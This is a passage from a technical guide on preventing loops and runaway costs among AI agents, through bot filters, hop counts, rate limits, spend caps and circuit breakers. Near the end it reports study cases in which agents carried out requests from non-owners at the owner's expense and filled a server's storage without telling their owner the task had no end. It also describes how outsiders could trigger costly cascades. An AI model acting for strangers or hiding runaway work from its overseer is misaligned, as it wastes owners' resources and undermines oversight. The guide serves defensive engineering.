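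The simplest filter stops an agent from answering itself. Bolt, Slack's toolkit for building Slack apps, includes one that is on by default. A Slack app has both a user ID and a bot ID. Bolt compares the sender of each event with both and drops the event if either matches. Both checks are needed because some messages carry a bot ID but no user ID. If a programmer writes the filter by hand and mistakenly compares a user ID with a bot ID, the two will never match and the agent will keep answering itself.

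The filter in Slack's toolkit doesn't stop a loop between two agents, because each agent is responding to the other's messages rather than its own. The shop's reply agent already ignored its own emails, but the exchange continued.

### Ignoring other bots

A broader filter ignores every message from a bot. Slack's *bot_message message* explains that a current app can recognise these messages by two payload fields, `bot_id` and `bot_profile`. Discord also labels bot accounts. If all the agents in the five-agent channel used this filter, a person's post could start five runs, but none of the five answers could start another, so R would be 0.

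OpenClaw's `allowBots` setting controls whether an agent accepts messages from other bots. OpenClaw used to ignore other bots on Discord unless the owner allowed them. According to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*, it now accepts bots' messages on Discord, Slack and Mattermost by default, under the same mention and access rules as other messages. OpenClaw's *Slack access control* describes a stricter rule for Slack channels, where it accepts a bot's messages only if the owner has listed the bot or an owner is a member of the channel. An owner who wants the agent to ignore bots should therefore set `allowBots` to false explicitly.

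When bot messages are allowed, OpenClaw relies on a rate limit. If two bots exchange more than 20 messages in 60 seconds, the software ignores messages between them for the next 60 seconds. A slower exchange can continue indefinitely. For example, two agents that each take four seconds to reply send 15 messages a minute between them, or 21,600 a day.

Bot filters fail when an agent posts through a person's account. OpenClaw allows this on Slack, where the agent reads and posts as the person who authorised it, and other members see only that person's name. The software ignores messages from that account so that the agent doesn't answer itself. But if two colleagues use this feature, each agent will treat the other's messages as a person's. The speed limit won't help, because it applies only to accounts that the chat service identifies as bots.

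An owner can also cause this problem by accident. In *Slack Create a Message module loops messages*, Bartek describes connecting a personal AI assistant to Slack through the automation service Make. The assistant posted its answers under a user's name, then received them as new messages to answer. He asked how to post as a bot instead. Email agents that send from their maker's mailbox have the same weakness, because the agent's emails and the maker's come from the same address.

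The speed limit has a different gap on Telegram, where a bot can post in the name of a channel. OpenClaw warns that these posts don't identify a bot as their author, so the limit doesn't apply to two bots that post only this way.

Blocking all bots also blocks useful work between agents. At Every, one agent could ask another for its instructions and merge them with its own, which a strict bot filter would have prevented. Allowing bots may not be enough to let agents work together. In *Help Request*, a user had set an agent on Discord to accept messages from bots and to answer without being mentioned, but another bot's mentions in threads still didn't start it. It's usually easier to keep the filter on and connect the two agents by a direct call, which appears as a single arrow in the trigger graph.

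### Answering only when mentioned

With a mention filter, an agent starts only when a message names it. Slack can apply this filter before a message reaches the owner's software, because an app that subscribes to Slack's *app_mention event* receives only the messages that mention it. Agents can still cooperate, because one agent can name another when it needs help.

However, many products also treat some messages without an explicit mention as mentions. OpenClaw requires a mention in Slack channels by default, but it counts a reply to the agent's message as one, along with any further message in a thread where the agent has taken part. This saves people from typing the agent's name every time. But if a person mentions two agents in one thread and both answer, each agent's later messages count as mentions of the other. If the owner also allows messages from bots, requiring a mention no longer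 stops the agents from starting each other. An owner who wants agents to share threads should turn off these implied mentions.

Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, works similarly. Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* explains that once the agent has joined a thread, it receives every reply without being mentioned. In the main channel, it answers when it judges that it can help. A member can tell it to answer only when mentioned, which it saves as an instruction for the channel, but it still receives replies in threads it has already joined until someone quiets each one. The agent also turns off its unprompted replies in a channel that stops giving it anything to answer. Another agent that kept asking questions might prevent that, so the combination is worth testing before both agents share a channel.

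Even a strict mention filter depends partly on how the models write. If an agent begins each reply by naming the agent it is answering, every reply counts as a mention and passes the filter. Nous Research's agent, Hermes, has an extra filter on Discord that keeps it silent when a message mentions others but not Hermes. That prevents several agents from answering a question meant for one, but it doesn't help when two agents address each other by name.

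### GitHub's rule for automated jobs

GitHub applies a kind of bot filter to a whole software project. Its automated jobs, called workflows, start when something happens in the project, such as a programmer uploading new code. Each workflow can use a temporary access key named `GITHUB_TOKEN`. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* states that events that a workflow causes using this key don't start new workflows, with a few exceptions.

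One workflow might run an agent that corrects code, while another runs an agent that reviews every upload and requests corrections. If the first agent uploads its correction with the project's key, the reviewing workflow doesn't start. The rule applies to every workflow in the project, so it also stops loops that pass through several workflows, which a filter on an agent's own messages can't do.

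One exception is for explicit commands to start a workflow, which always work. An owner can use them to chain workflows deliberately, but could also create a loop. The other exception is for proposed code changes. When a workflow opens or updates a proposal, the workflows that respond to it wait until someone with permission to change the project approves them. GitHub's instructions for version 3.20 of Enterprise Server, the edition companies run on their own machines, don't list this second exception.

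The protection doesn't apply if the workflow uses a different token. For owners who want tests to run on an agent's changes without waiting for approval, GitHub suggests using a personal access token or one that belongs to a separate app. Events caused with those tokens start workflows as usual, so if a workflow starts on every push and also pushes with a personal access token, each run will start the next one.

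### What email learned from automatic replies

Email had this problem long before language models. Out-of-office programs, mailing lists and virus scanners all send automatic messages, and any two of them can answer each other. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), also known as RFC 3834, sets out rules to prevent this.

The main rule uses an email header, a line of information that most mail programs hide. An automatic reply should carry the header `Auto-Submitted: auto-replied`. An email that a program sends on a schedule should carry the value `auto-generated` instead. A program shouldn't answer an email with either value.

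Moore adds a second safeguard. Every email has a return address for delivery problems, which can differ from the sender's visible address. Automatic replies should go to this return address and can leave their own empty. Programs must not reply to an empty address, so the exchange ends even if the other program ignores the `Auto-Submitted` header.

The shop could apply the first rule as a trigger filter. In the version with improved triggers, 30 percent of the reply agent's answers brought back an automatic acknowledgement, and R for the whole system was 0.8. If every acknowledgement carries the header and the trigger ignores messages that have it, only the loop between the shop's own agents remains, and R falls to about 0.63. R would stay at that level even if the share of customers with automatic acknowledgements doubled, whereas without the filter it would rise to 1.

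Another rule limits notices such as "I'm away until Monday" to one per sender within several days, and Moore recommends seven days as the default. Even without headers, two out-of-office programs that follow this rule will stop after one notice each. The rule doesn't suit an agent that answers customers, because a customer with two questions in a week needs two answers. It also covers only repeats of the same response, and a language model rarely writes the same email twice. The shop could still use it for acknowledgements, so that each customer gets at most one "we have received your message" a week.

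An email agent doesn't necessarily follow any of these rules. If its tool sends email through an ordinary mailbox, the header appears only if somebody has programmed the tool to add it. The owner can check for the header by emailing the agent and looking at the full headers of its reply. The owner can also test whether the agent obeys the marker by sending it an email marked `auto-replied` and seeing if it answers.

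If a shop's agent doesn't reply to emails marked as automatic, it will ignore real questions from customers who use agents. Suppose a customer's agent asks where a parcel is and truthfully marks its email as automatic. The customer would get no answer, but would have got one if the agent had left out the marker. Owners would then have a reason not to mark their agents' emails.

An early draft of the header from the IETF, which develops internet standards, included the value "inter-application" for mail between programs. A number after the value rose as the programs answered each other, and the recipient was responsible for stopping the exchange when the number got too high. This could have let two agents ask and answer a few questions without continuing forever. The version that Moore published keeps the labels but leaves out the number.

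### Counting the servers an email has passed through

Mail servers use a count to stop a different kind of loop. Each server that handles an email adds a `Received` header, and most servers refuse an email that has too many. Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, gives typical limits of 25 for the older server sendmail and 100 for qmail. SparkPost's Momentum server defaults to 20. O'Reilly's sendmail manual recommends at least 50 and notes that RFC 2821, the predecessor of the delivery standard RFC 5321, suggests 100.

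The higher limits exist because some legitimate emails take long routes. *Re: suspected mail loop - Not* (Dukhovni, 2023) is a reply to an administrator whose mail server had flagged an email from IBM as a loop. The email had 29 `Received` headers, all apparently genuine, and Dukhovni suggested that it might have gone through mailing lists and a forwarding address.

This count stops an email that servers keep forwarding in a circle. *Delivered-To Header Field* (Crocker, 2022) gives the example of two mailing lists that are each a member of the other. It also describes a header that records each address an email has reached. A server can use this header to recognise the loop the first time the email comes back, instead of after it has passed through 25 or 100 servers.

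Neither header would stop the shop's agents. A reply is a new email and doesn't inherit the `Received` headers of the email it answers. The two-thousandth email in the exchange might therefore have three `Received` headers, just as the second did.

### Carrying a hop count from run to run

For a hop count to work for agents, it has to carry over from a message to its reply. Suppose the shop's software attaches a count to every email and starts an agent only if the count is below 4. A customer's email has a count of 0. When a run sends an email, the software sets that email's count to one more than the count of the email that started the run.

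The table compares two versions of the same exchange. In the first, the software always passes the count on. In the second, the checking agent writes a new email instead of replying, and the software treats a missing count as 0.

| Run | Agent | Count passed on: received → sent | Count lost: received → sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reply | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| 2 | Checking | 1 → 2 | 1 → none |
| 3 | Reply | 2 → 3 | 0 → 1 |
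| 4 | Checking | 3 → 4 | 1 → none |
| 5 | Reply | 4, so no run starts | 0 → 1 |

In the first version, the count limits the exchange to four runs, whatever the models write. In the second, the count never rises above 1, so the exchange can continue forever, even though both triggers check the count every time.

To prevent this, the software should keep the count with the run and add it to every reply, new email or file change the run makes, so that the model doesn't have to copy it. If an email from a customer has no count, the trigger should treat the count as 0. If an email from one of the shop's own agents has no count, something has gone wrong, and the trigger should hold the email for a person.

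Timers also lose the count. If a run saves a task and a heartbeat picks it up half an hour later, the new run looks as if only the clock started it, so the software has to save the count with the task. Direct calls between agents can also drop the count, so an owner who connects agents through a shared protocol such as A2A (Agent2Agent) should send a test call with a count of 3 and check what count the other agent receives.

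A customer's agent won't return a count it wasn't built to handle, so the shop can keep its own count for each conversation with an outsider. Replies normally carry a `References` header that lists the identifiers of earlier emails in the conversation, and the shop's software can use it to find the right count. But an outside agent that starts a fresh email will appear to be starting a new conversation.

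A hop count limits how long a chain can get but not how many chains there are. In the five-agent channel, suppose every agent answers every message but its own and the limit is again 4. A person's post starts 5 runs, the answers start 20 more, and the next two rounds start 80 and 320, for a total of 425. With a limit of 16, the total could exceed seven billion.

OpenClaw therefore limits groups of agents to 4 rounds of answers to one message and 32 runs in total, and it stops earlier if every agent passes. The five agents could complete the first two rounds, which take 25 runs, but would reach the 32-run limit early in the third.

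### How AWS stops repeated calls

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built a hop count into Lambda, a service that runs a customer's code whenever an event occurs. Many companies use Lambda to connect systems, and an agent's trigger can run on it. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes the basic problem, in which a function (a piece of code) reads a message from a queue and writes its result to the same queue, which starts the function again.

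The count works like this:

1. An event starts the function, and AWS attaches a small record to the event.
2. When the function sends something to another supported AWS service, AWS's software passes the record on and updates the count.
3. If that output starts the function again, the count shows how often the function has already run in this chain.
4. After about 16 runs, Lambda refuses to start the function again for that chain and notifies the owner.

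Events from other triggers still start the function. AWS calls the count "lineage", but to learn why the loop happened, an owner needs a fuller record that shows which run led to which. If the shop's two agents ran as separate functions, their exchange would stop after about 32 runs, because the limit applies to each function.

The feature is free and on by default. On 31 August 2026, AWS (2026) extended it to all its commercial regions. But it works only if every step in the loop passes the count on. AWS lists its queue, notification, file-storage and custom event services as supported, and warns that Lambda can't detect a loop that goes through another service, such as the database DynamoDB. The function must also use a recent enough version of AWS's programming tools. If an agent sends an ordinary email that comes back as a new event, the count would probably restart from zero, as it did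 for the checking agent.

A limit of 16 can also stop legitimate work. Some programs fetch a long list by reading one page and then sending themselves a message to read the next. The limit would stop such a program before it got halfway through a 40-page list. The owner can turn detection off for that function, but AWS then stops reporting how many repeated runs it would have blocked.

A blocked message stays in the queue. Lambda blocks it again on each retry until the message reaches the queue's own retry limit and moves to a separate queue for failed messages. If the owner has set that second queue to start the same function, the failed messages create another loop. When a function receives several messages at once, AWS uses the highest count among them and drops the whole batch if that count is above 16. A new customer's question can therefore get stuck if it arrives with a message from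 a loop.

AWS says its warnings can take up to three and a half hours to arrive, and it sends at most one email a day for each function. The loop has already stopped by the time a warning arrives, but any customer whose message was blocked is still waiting.

### Recognising events that have already arrived

Rejecting events whose identifier has already appeared also keeps R down. Slack makes this possible by giving each event an `event_id` that is unique across all of Slack (*The Events API*). Without the check, duplicates that start extra runs raise R in proportion. If R is 0.9 and 12 percent of events arrive twice, R rises to just over 1, and exchanges that would have ended may continue.

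The check doesn't stop a loop whose R is already 1 or more, because each reply is a new event with its own identifier. Comparing the text instead would catch two ticket systems that send each other the same acknowledgement, but two language models will usually word each message differently, as Cash and Claudius did in their repeated farewells. Comparing meaning might catch these loops, but it would also reject a customer's message that repeats a question because the first answer didn't help.

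### An option to say nothing

A run that gets past these filters won't start another agent if it can end without sending anything. For background tasks, OpenClaw discards any answer that consists only of the code `NO_REPLY`. PraisonAI, another framework for building agents, accepts the same code if the owner turns the option on.

Both require an exact match. If the model writes "NO_REPLY, since Ash has already answered this", the software sends the whole sentence, and the other agents receive it as a new message. Matching the code anywhere in the text would prevent that, but it would also silence an agent that was explaining the code to a user.

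OpenClaw's *Ambient room events* describes a newer method for group chats that makes silence the default. Messages that don't mention the agent still start a run, but the model's text stays private, and the model has to call a separate message tool to post. A mistake usually leads to a missing message instead of an unwanted one, which is much safer in a channel with many agents.

The missing messages can be hard to explain, though. An agent with OpenClaw's "coding" set of tools doesn't have the message tool, so it reads everything in the room but can't post. A model that often fails to call tools will write good answers that nobody sees. OpenClaw records these answers in its log, and suggests checking the log when a room shows token use but no messages.

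This option leaves the decision to the model, so it lowers R without setting a bound. Every message also still starts a run, so the model still has to read each one.

### A second agent that checks replies

An owner can also have a boss agent read each proposed reply and decide whether the agent that wrote it should send it. Brandon Gell, chief operating officer of the company Every, described this approach. Every had told its agents not to add anything unless it was useful, but he said they weren't great at following this. As an example of using a boss agent, he cited Anthropic's shop, which he said started to become profitable as soon as it had one. But he called the method expensive, and he expects better models to eventually make this judgment without a separate boss.

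Anthropic's own account of the shop gives this less support. The boss agent, Seymour Cash, usually approved lenient treatment of customers. The shop may have earned more after Cash arrived, but that doesn't show Cash's decisions were the reason. Cash was also one of the two agents that chatted all night. Gell's example is also about business decisions, such as whether to give a discount. An agent that is good at those may still be poor at judging whether a conversation needs another message.

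In the five-agent channel where R was 1.2, such a checker must reject more than one reply in six to bring R below 1. If it approved eight replies for each one it rejected, as Cash did with customers' requests, R would still be about 1.07. Rejecting half would bring R down to 0.6. The checker needs a second model call for every draft, even the ones it rejects, so it makes sense to apply the cheaper filters first.

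Where a checker sends its verdict matters as much as how strict it is. The boss, Cash, and the shopkeeper, Claudius, talked in a shared channel, so each comment from Cash was a new message for Claudius to answer. A checker should return only "send" or "don't send" to the software, which acts on the verdict without posting it. If the checker can also ask for changes, the owner needs to limit how many times it can send a draft back.

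The shop could have the checking agent read each answer before it goes to the customer. The software would then add the missing tracking number or ask the reply agent for one revision, and the customer would get a single complete email. No comments would arrive in the inbox, so the trigger graph would no longer have an arrow from the checking agent back to the reply agent.

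## Limiting the number of runs and what they cost

The shop's filters and hop counts can miss a loop, for example when an email loses its hop count or an agent posts through a person's account. A limit on how often agents run still works in those cases, because the software can enforce it by counting runs, without recognising the loop.

### A welcome message sent all night

*400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, by a developer who writes as nerudek_vibecoder, describes an incident in a system of four agents in May 2026. The coordinating agent noticed a new agent on the network and sent it a welcome message with setup instructions. The new agent's connection was unstable, so it kept disappearing and reappearing, and the coordinator sent another welcome message each time it came back. Connecting software passed on every copy, and each copy started a new session, a run with no memory of the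 earlier ones.

Every session loaded the agent's full instructions, memory and tool descriptions before dealing with the message. The developer reports 5,080 sessions in about 15 hours, or 5.6 a minute, and some 400 million input tokens, or about 79,000 per session. The agents replied normally throughout, and no alarm went off. The bill was only $22.97 because the agents used a cheap model from DeepSeek. The developer estimates that the same loop would have cost about $1,245 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

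Each session had a token budget and stayed within it. The software also limited the rate of requests, but the loop was slow enough to stay under that limit. The developer checked a usage dashboard once a day.

The case rests on one person's account, and some of the figures conflict. The post gives 5,080 both as the number of sessions and as the number of requests to the model. It describes one welcome message every 60 to 90 seconds, which would be only 600 to 900 sessions in 15 hours, each with several requests. The 400 million tokens probably include ordinary work, since a normal heavy day used about 100 million. The developer first saw the spike on Sunday at 8:03 a.m. but found more usage on Monday morning, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 15 hours.

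### The token bucket

A common way to limit runs is a rule called the token bucket. "Token" here means a permit to start a run, not a unit of text. The rule works like this:

1. The bucket starts full, with b permits.
2. Each run uses up one permit when it starts.
3. New permits arrive at a steady rate r, but the bucket never holds more than b.
4. When the bucket is empty, a new run has to wait for a permit, or the software refuses it.

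At the start of any period of length t, the bucket holds at most b permits, and at most rt more arrive during the period. So at most b + rt runs can start in that time, whatever the models write.

A bucket that holds 10 runs and refills at 6 an hour would have limited the welcome messages to 10 + 6 × 15 = 100 runs in 15 hours. It would have been empty within two minutes, and after that one run could have started every ten minutes. At 79,000 tokens each, 100 runs would have used about 8 million tokens, or 2 percent of what the loop used.

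If there were only about 750 sessions, each used more than 500,000 tokens, and 100 of them would have used about 53 million. A limit on runs therefore limits token use only if each run has a limit too. A second developer's account, Mumega's *What 1.191B Tokens Taught Us About Agent Supervision*, shows this more clearly. The agents it describes had a rule to acknowledge every progress report and immediately assign the next step. On 9 May 2026, following this rule used about 1.19 billion tokens in six hours. The numbered steps run from 85 to 172, which suggests 88 steps of about 13.5 million tokens each. The same bucket would have allowed 46 of them, which would have used about 620 million tokens.

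A token bucket also doesn't limit the loop's total number of runs, because new permits keep arriving and the loop can continue forever at the slower rate. Whether it does depends on whether the software delays or refuses runs that have no permit. Suppose the shop's two agents share this bucket and exchange one email a minute from Friday evening to Monday morning. If runs wait for permits, 370 can start over the 60 hours instead of 3,600. If the software refuses them, the exchange ends after 11 runs, because the twelfth email gets no reply and neither agent has another email to answer. Refusing runs wouldn't have ended the overnight loop, since the welcome messages kept coming whether or not anyone answered.

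### Simultaneous runs, delays and replies per thread

GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's software for running agents as automated jobs, combines several other limits. By default, only one agent job at a time can use a given AI engine, even if the jobs belong to different workflows, according to GitHub's *Concurrency Control*. If each run takes three minutes, no more than 20 can finish in an hour. This limit works well in the five-agent channel, where one message can start several runs at once. It has no effect when two agents trigger each other in turn, because only one of them runs at a time.

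The same software waits ten seconds between assigning tasks to agents and five seconds between starting other workflows, and owners can't turn these delays off. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that the delays prevent bursts. They do little to limit a slow loop. Even with ten seconds between the overnight sessions, 5,400 could have started in 15 hours, more than the developer reported.

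A delay that doubles after each reply is much more effective. If an agent waits one minute before its first reply, two before the second and four before the third, it can send only nine replies in 15 hours. The delay should return to one minute when a person writes, so that customers don't wait for hours because two agents were talking.

By default, GitHub also lets a run assign work to only one other agent, which keeps R at or below 1. But R was exactly 1 in the shop with the shared inbox, so this limit wouldn't have ended that exchange.

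Limiting the number of replies per thread ends a chain. When one OpenClaw agent messages another directly, the two can alternate replies up to a maximum. In the June 2026 version, the maximum was 5 by default, and owners could choose any number from 0 to 20. OpenClaw's September documentation mentions only a "built-in limit". Group threads have a limit of 32 runs, and the software reserves a place for each run before it starts. Otherwise, several agents starting at the same moment could all take the last place.

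### What the limit should count

An owner can apply a limit at five levels, and each leaves different gaps.

| A limit for each | In the overnight loop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Every session passed | Any number of separate runs |
| Agent | Could have stopped it | Loops spread thinly across many agents |
| Conversation | Each session probably counted as new | Agents that start a new thread |
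| Lineage | Each welcome probably counted as a new outside event | Runs whose link to earlier ones is lost |
| Account | Could have stopped it, but only at a high total | Small loops hidden in normal use |

A limit for each agent would have suited this case best, because all the sessions belonged to the agent that received the welcomes. It would work less well for a busy customer service agent, since it would count runs started by customers together with runs started by loops. A limit for each lineage is better for that agent. Each customer's question might be allowed at most eight runs, and a hundred customers could still write on the same day.

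A limit on the runs in each lineage might not have stopped the overnight loop, because the unstable connection alone may have caused the new agent to be rediscovered each time. In that case, no earlier run caused the later ones, and even a perfect record of lineage would have shown thousands of unrelated events. The developer, however, draws the events as a circle, in which a response leads to the new agent being rediscovered and welcomed again.

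The effect of a rate limit also depends on how the product defines a conversation. OpenClaw lets each pair of bots exchange at most 20 events a minute. On Telegram, it counts all the topics in a forum chat together, so the bots can't get a new allowance by changing topics. But five bots form ten pairs, so together they could still produce 200 events a minute.

GitHub lets a project's owner limit each user to between 1 and 10 runs in a set period, which is an hour by default. Users who can edit the project are exempt unless the owner removes the exemption, so an agent that works through a maintainer's account would be exempt too.

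GitHub's daily token cap has a more serious gap, because it doesn't apply to certain runs that other workflows start. Those are the runs an owner would most want to count in a chain of workflows. GitHub's *Cost Management* describes the cap as a limit on what one workflow can use in 24 hours for the same user, and it is off by default. GitHub does group related runs into "episodes" and add up their cost, so the owner can see the total for a cascade afterwards.

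### Providers' own rate limits

Model providers limit requests to protect their services, but these limits are usually too high to catch a loop. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket for each organisation, with standard limits that start at 1,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute, depending on the model. The overnight loop averaged 5.6 requests and about 444,000 input tokens a minute, so these limits wouldn't have stopped it. By default, text reread from a temporary store doesn't count towards Anthropic's input limit, so sessions that load the same instructions every time can use even more input before they reach it.

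Copilot Studio's quotas would also have allowed the loop in most cases. Microsoft allows 100 AI messages a minute and 2,000 an hour in an environment (a workspace for a group of agents) billed by usage. If each session counted as one message, the loop sent 339 an hour. Only the 200-an-hour quota for trial and developer environments would have slowed it.

### Alerts and ceilings

A spending alert notifies someone when costs reach a set amount, while a ceiling stops further use, though the two can look alike on a settings page. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that requests continue after an alert, and that the monthly limit stops them only if the owner turns on "Enforce a hard limit". OpenAI's earlier monthly budget had no such option. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes a description of it as a "soft" threshold that didn't interrupt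 requests. An owner who set a budget under the earlier system should check whether it now stops requests.

An alert helps only if somebody reads it in time and can stop the agents. The developer estimated that the overnight loop would have cost $83 an hour with Claude Sonnet. If an alert had gone out at 11 p.m. and nobody had read it until 8 a.m., the loop would have cost about $750 in between. The alert should also go to an address that no agent watches, because otherwise it becomes another event that can start an agent.

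Spending caps can also take effect late. Google offers caps on its Gemini models but warns in *Billing* that cost data can arrive up to about ten minutes late and that agent sessions may exceed the cap. Ten minutes of the overnight loop would have cost about $14 at the Claude Sonnet estimate, which most businesses could accept. Bitcot_Kaushal, a user on LangChain's forum, reports that an OpenAI account's balance went negative despite a hard limit, but doesn't give the amount.

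Copilot Studio administrators can give each agent a monthly limit with a hard stop that turns the agent off, according to Microsoft's *Manage Copilot Studio credits and capacity*. Microsoft also disables agents when an organisation reaches 125 percent of its prepaid credits. But Microsoft's *FAQ for Copilot Studio billing and licensing* notes that usage figures are added up daily and may be late. If the hard stop depends on those figures, a loop could run all night before the agent is turned off.

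| Provider or platform | Ceiling | Active by default | Delay or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month by tier; owners can set less | Yes, except on custom plans | No owner-set limit on the default workspace |
| OpenAI | Monthly, for a project or organisation | Only OpenAI's own usage limit | "Not instantaneous" |
| Google | From $250 a month by tier; owners can cap a project | Only the tier cap | About 10 minutes; agent sessions may overrun |
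| Microsoft | Monthly credits for each Copilot Studio agent | No | Usage data may be a day late |
| GitHub | Tokens in 24 hours for one workflow and user | No | Skips some runs that other workflows start |

The overnight loop on Claude Sonnet would have stopped after about six hours under a $500 monthly cap, assuming no earlier spending that month, but would have run to the end under the $200,000 cap. A company that grows into a higher tier therefore loses protection without changing any setting.

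A prepaid balance also limits spending, and this limit may have ended the offsite planning at HurumoAI. Google lets customers buy credits automatically when the balance gets low, which removes the limit. An owner who turns on automatic purchases should also set Google's separate monthly limit on them at the same time.

Another way to avoid relying on late billing data is to estimate the cost of each request before sending it. Hadrian, software that sits between agents and model providers, reserves an estimated cost for each request and rejects any request that would exceed the budget. When the answer arrives, it replaces the estimate with the actual cost. The default estimate is 10 cents, so if ten simultaneous requests cost 50 cents each, Hadrian would reserve only $1 for $5 of spending. To keep spending within the budget, the estimate has to be close to the highest likely cost of a request.

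### Circuit breakers

A rate limit lets a loop continue slowly, and the loop may take days to reach a monthly ceiling. A circuit breaker cuts an agent off as soon as its activity looks abnormal. Microsoft's *The economics of agent optimization* compares a budget alert to a smoke detector and argues that an agent "also needs a circuit breaker", because it can keep retrying between budget checks. Microsoft's open-source toolkit for governing agents includes circuit breakers to defend against cascading failures (Microsoft, 2026).

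*Agent SRE*, a software package for running agents reliably, has a breaker with the three usual states. The names come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means that work can flow:

- **Closed.** Runs start normally while the software watches for trouble.
- **Open.** The breaker has tripped, and no runs start.
- **Half-open.** After a wait, a few trial runs go through. If they succeed, the breaker closes, and if they fail, it opens again.

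Engineers designed circuit breakers for services that stop responding, so breakers usually count errors. A breaker that counts errors would not have tripped in the overnight loop, because every session succeeded. To catch loops, the breaker has to count runs, tokens or repeated events. In the half-open state, a trial run in a loop will also succeed, so the breaker will let the loop start again. After a suspected loop, it is safer to keep the breaker open until a person has found the cause.

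The breaker can use the token bucket's refusals as its signal. If normal traffic rarely empties the bucket, the breaker could trip after 20 refused runs in an hour. At 5.6 sessions a minute, the overnight loop would have tripped it within about six minutes, after ten sessions. At one message every 75 seconds, the loop would have tripped it after 43 minutes and 14 sessions. Either way, the agent would have been off for the rest of the night instead of starting a session every ten minutes.

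### What the limits cost

A limit that stops a loop also stops any legitimate work that arrives at the same time. If runs wait for permits, urgent messages can get stuck in the queue behind the loop's events. With a refill of 6 an hour, the 4,980 overnight sessions that didn't get a permit would have taken nearly five weeks to clear. The queue therefore needs a maximum length, an expiry time for old events and a separate allowance for messages from people.

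Refusing runs avoids the queue but can lose work. For ordinary workflows, GitHub blocks runs beyond 500 in ten seconds instead of queueing them, so the work those events should have started is never done. The owner should keep a list of refused events, as with filtered emails.

When agents share a limit, one agent can use it up and stop the others. When an account reaches its tier cap, Google pauses every project linked to that account until the next month. If an experiment got into a loop and reached the cap on 24 May, the company's unrelated customer service agent would be off for more than a week. Microsoft warns that agents in the same environment draw on the same quotas, and suggests putting busy agents in separate environments.

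Owners can also reserve part of an allowance. In an example from Microsoft, a company has 25,000 Copilot credits and assigns 10,000 to one environment. If other environments use up the shared credits and Microsoft disables their agents, the agents in the first environment can keep working until they have used its 10,000. Limits on Anthropic's workspaces can similarly reserve capacity. If an organisation can send 40,000 input tokens a minute, limiting one workspace to 30,000 leaves at least 10,000 for the others.

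Cutting off a run midway can be worse than never starting it. An agent that reorders stock might record a purchase order, then lose access to the model before emailing the supplier. The order would look complete in the company's records, but no stock would arrive. Most of the monthly ceilings reduce this risk by letting current work finish. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that requests already under way continue, and Copilot Studio lets the current conversation end. A run usually needs several requests, though, so the next one can still fail.

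Limits on a single run are more likely to interrupt it. GitHub gives its agents 20 minutes by default. It also warns an agent that is approaching its token limit, which gives the agent a chance to finish or leave a note. Before a run starts, an owner can also check that enough of the budget remains for the whole task.

People may respond to a blocked agent by removing the limit. On Google Cloud, if someone lifts a cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount, so an owner who restores service before fixing a loop may no longer have that cap. Software can make a similar mistake by retrying. When an organisation reaches its monthly cap, Anthropic returns the same general error type as for a short-term rate limit, but retries keep failing until access resumes. The agent's software needs to check the more specific error code and stop retrying.

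### Setting the numbers from normal traffic

Microsoft recommends estimating both average and peak traffic over short periods. Monthly totals are a poor guide for setting limits because a quiet month can contain one very busy hour. For a token bucket, the owner can check a few weeks of records for the largest number of runs in any ten minutes, hour and day. Those records should not include loops, or the limits will be set high enough to allow loops.

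Suppose the shop's busiest periods look like the ones below, and the owner is considering a refill of 6 an hour. The burst has to be large enough to cover the runs in each period that exceed the refill.

| Period | Most runs | Permits refilled | Burst needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 day | 70 | 144 | 0 |

A burst of 6 would be just enough, so a burst of 10 leaves some room. In a long loop, though, the refill rate affects the number of runs more than the burst does. A burst of 12 with a refill of 3 an hour would also cover this traffic, and it would allow only 57 runs in 15 hours instead of 100.

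The spending limit for each run should be based on the most expensive normal runs rather than the average. The University of Washington's *SyFI TraceLab* found that coding-agent sessions cost $0.79 at the median and $11.80 on average, while the most expensive one percent cost at least $209. A $5 limit is well above the median but would interrupt some of the longest legitimate work. A $209 limit would interrupt only about one session in 100, but 100 runaway sessions could then cost $20,900, so the agents' owner also needs a daily limit.

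The shop's agents are much cheaper to run. If each run costs about 10 cents, the busiest normal day costs $7. The owner could set an alert at $10 and a daily ceiling at $20, or slightly lower if costs are reported late. Because the main providers' caps are monthly, the shop's own software would have to enforce the daily ceiling. A monthly cap at the provider is still useful in case that software fails.

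Before turning the limits on, the owner can apply them to the old records and list every run they would have blocked. If the list includes runs for real customers, the limits are too tight. The owner can also simulate a loop to check that the breaker trips.

Normal traffic changes, so the limits need regular review. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) reports that daily token use in the project that develops Agentic Workflows nearly doubled in two months, with a peak of 138 million tokens on 29 May. A limit set at one and a half times the earlier level would have started blocking runs. The owner should find out why use has grown before raising the limit, because the increase may come from customers or from a loop that is still small.

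## Guarding against outsiders who start a cascade

If a trigger fires on any incoming email, anyone who knows the address can start a run at the owner's expense. An email costs almost nothing to send, but each run costs the shop about 10 cents, so 200 emails would use up its daily ceiling of $20. If each email can lead to four runs, 50 emails would be enough. Customers would then get no answers until the next day.

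### What strangers did in Agents of Chaos

OpenClaw's security advice is to keep untrusted people out of channels where they could message an agent. Shapira and colleagues deliberately ignored this advice, so their results show what can happen without that protection. An agent that answers customers can't be fully protected this way, because it has to accept messages from strangers.

The agents carried out most requests that didn't look harmful, no matter who made them. One person who wasn't the owner asked an agent to find a way to put an image on the web, which used the owner's tokens without benefiting the owner. The hour-long relay between Ash and Flux also began with a request from someone who owned neither agent.

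The storage overload also began with a request. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her. Each created a file about her and added to it after every exchange. Their owner watched the server's storage use rise each time, but neither agent told him that the task had no end.

The researcher then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 MB. After the tenth, the mail server stopped working normally. She ended the test there because she needed email to reach the agents.

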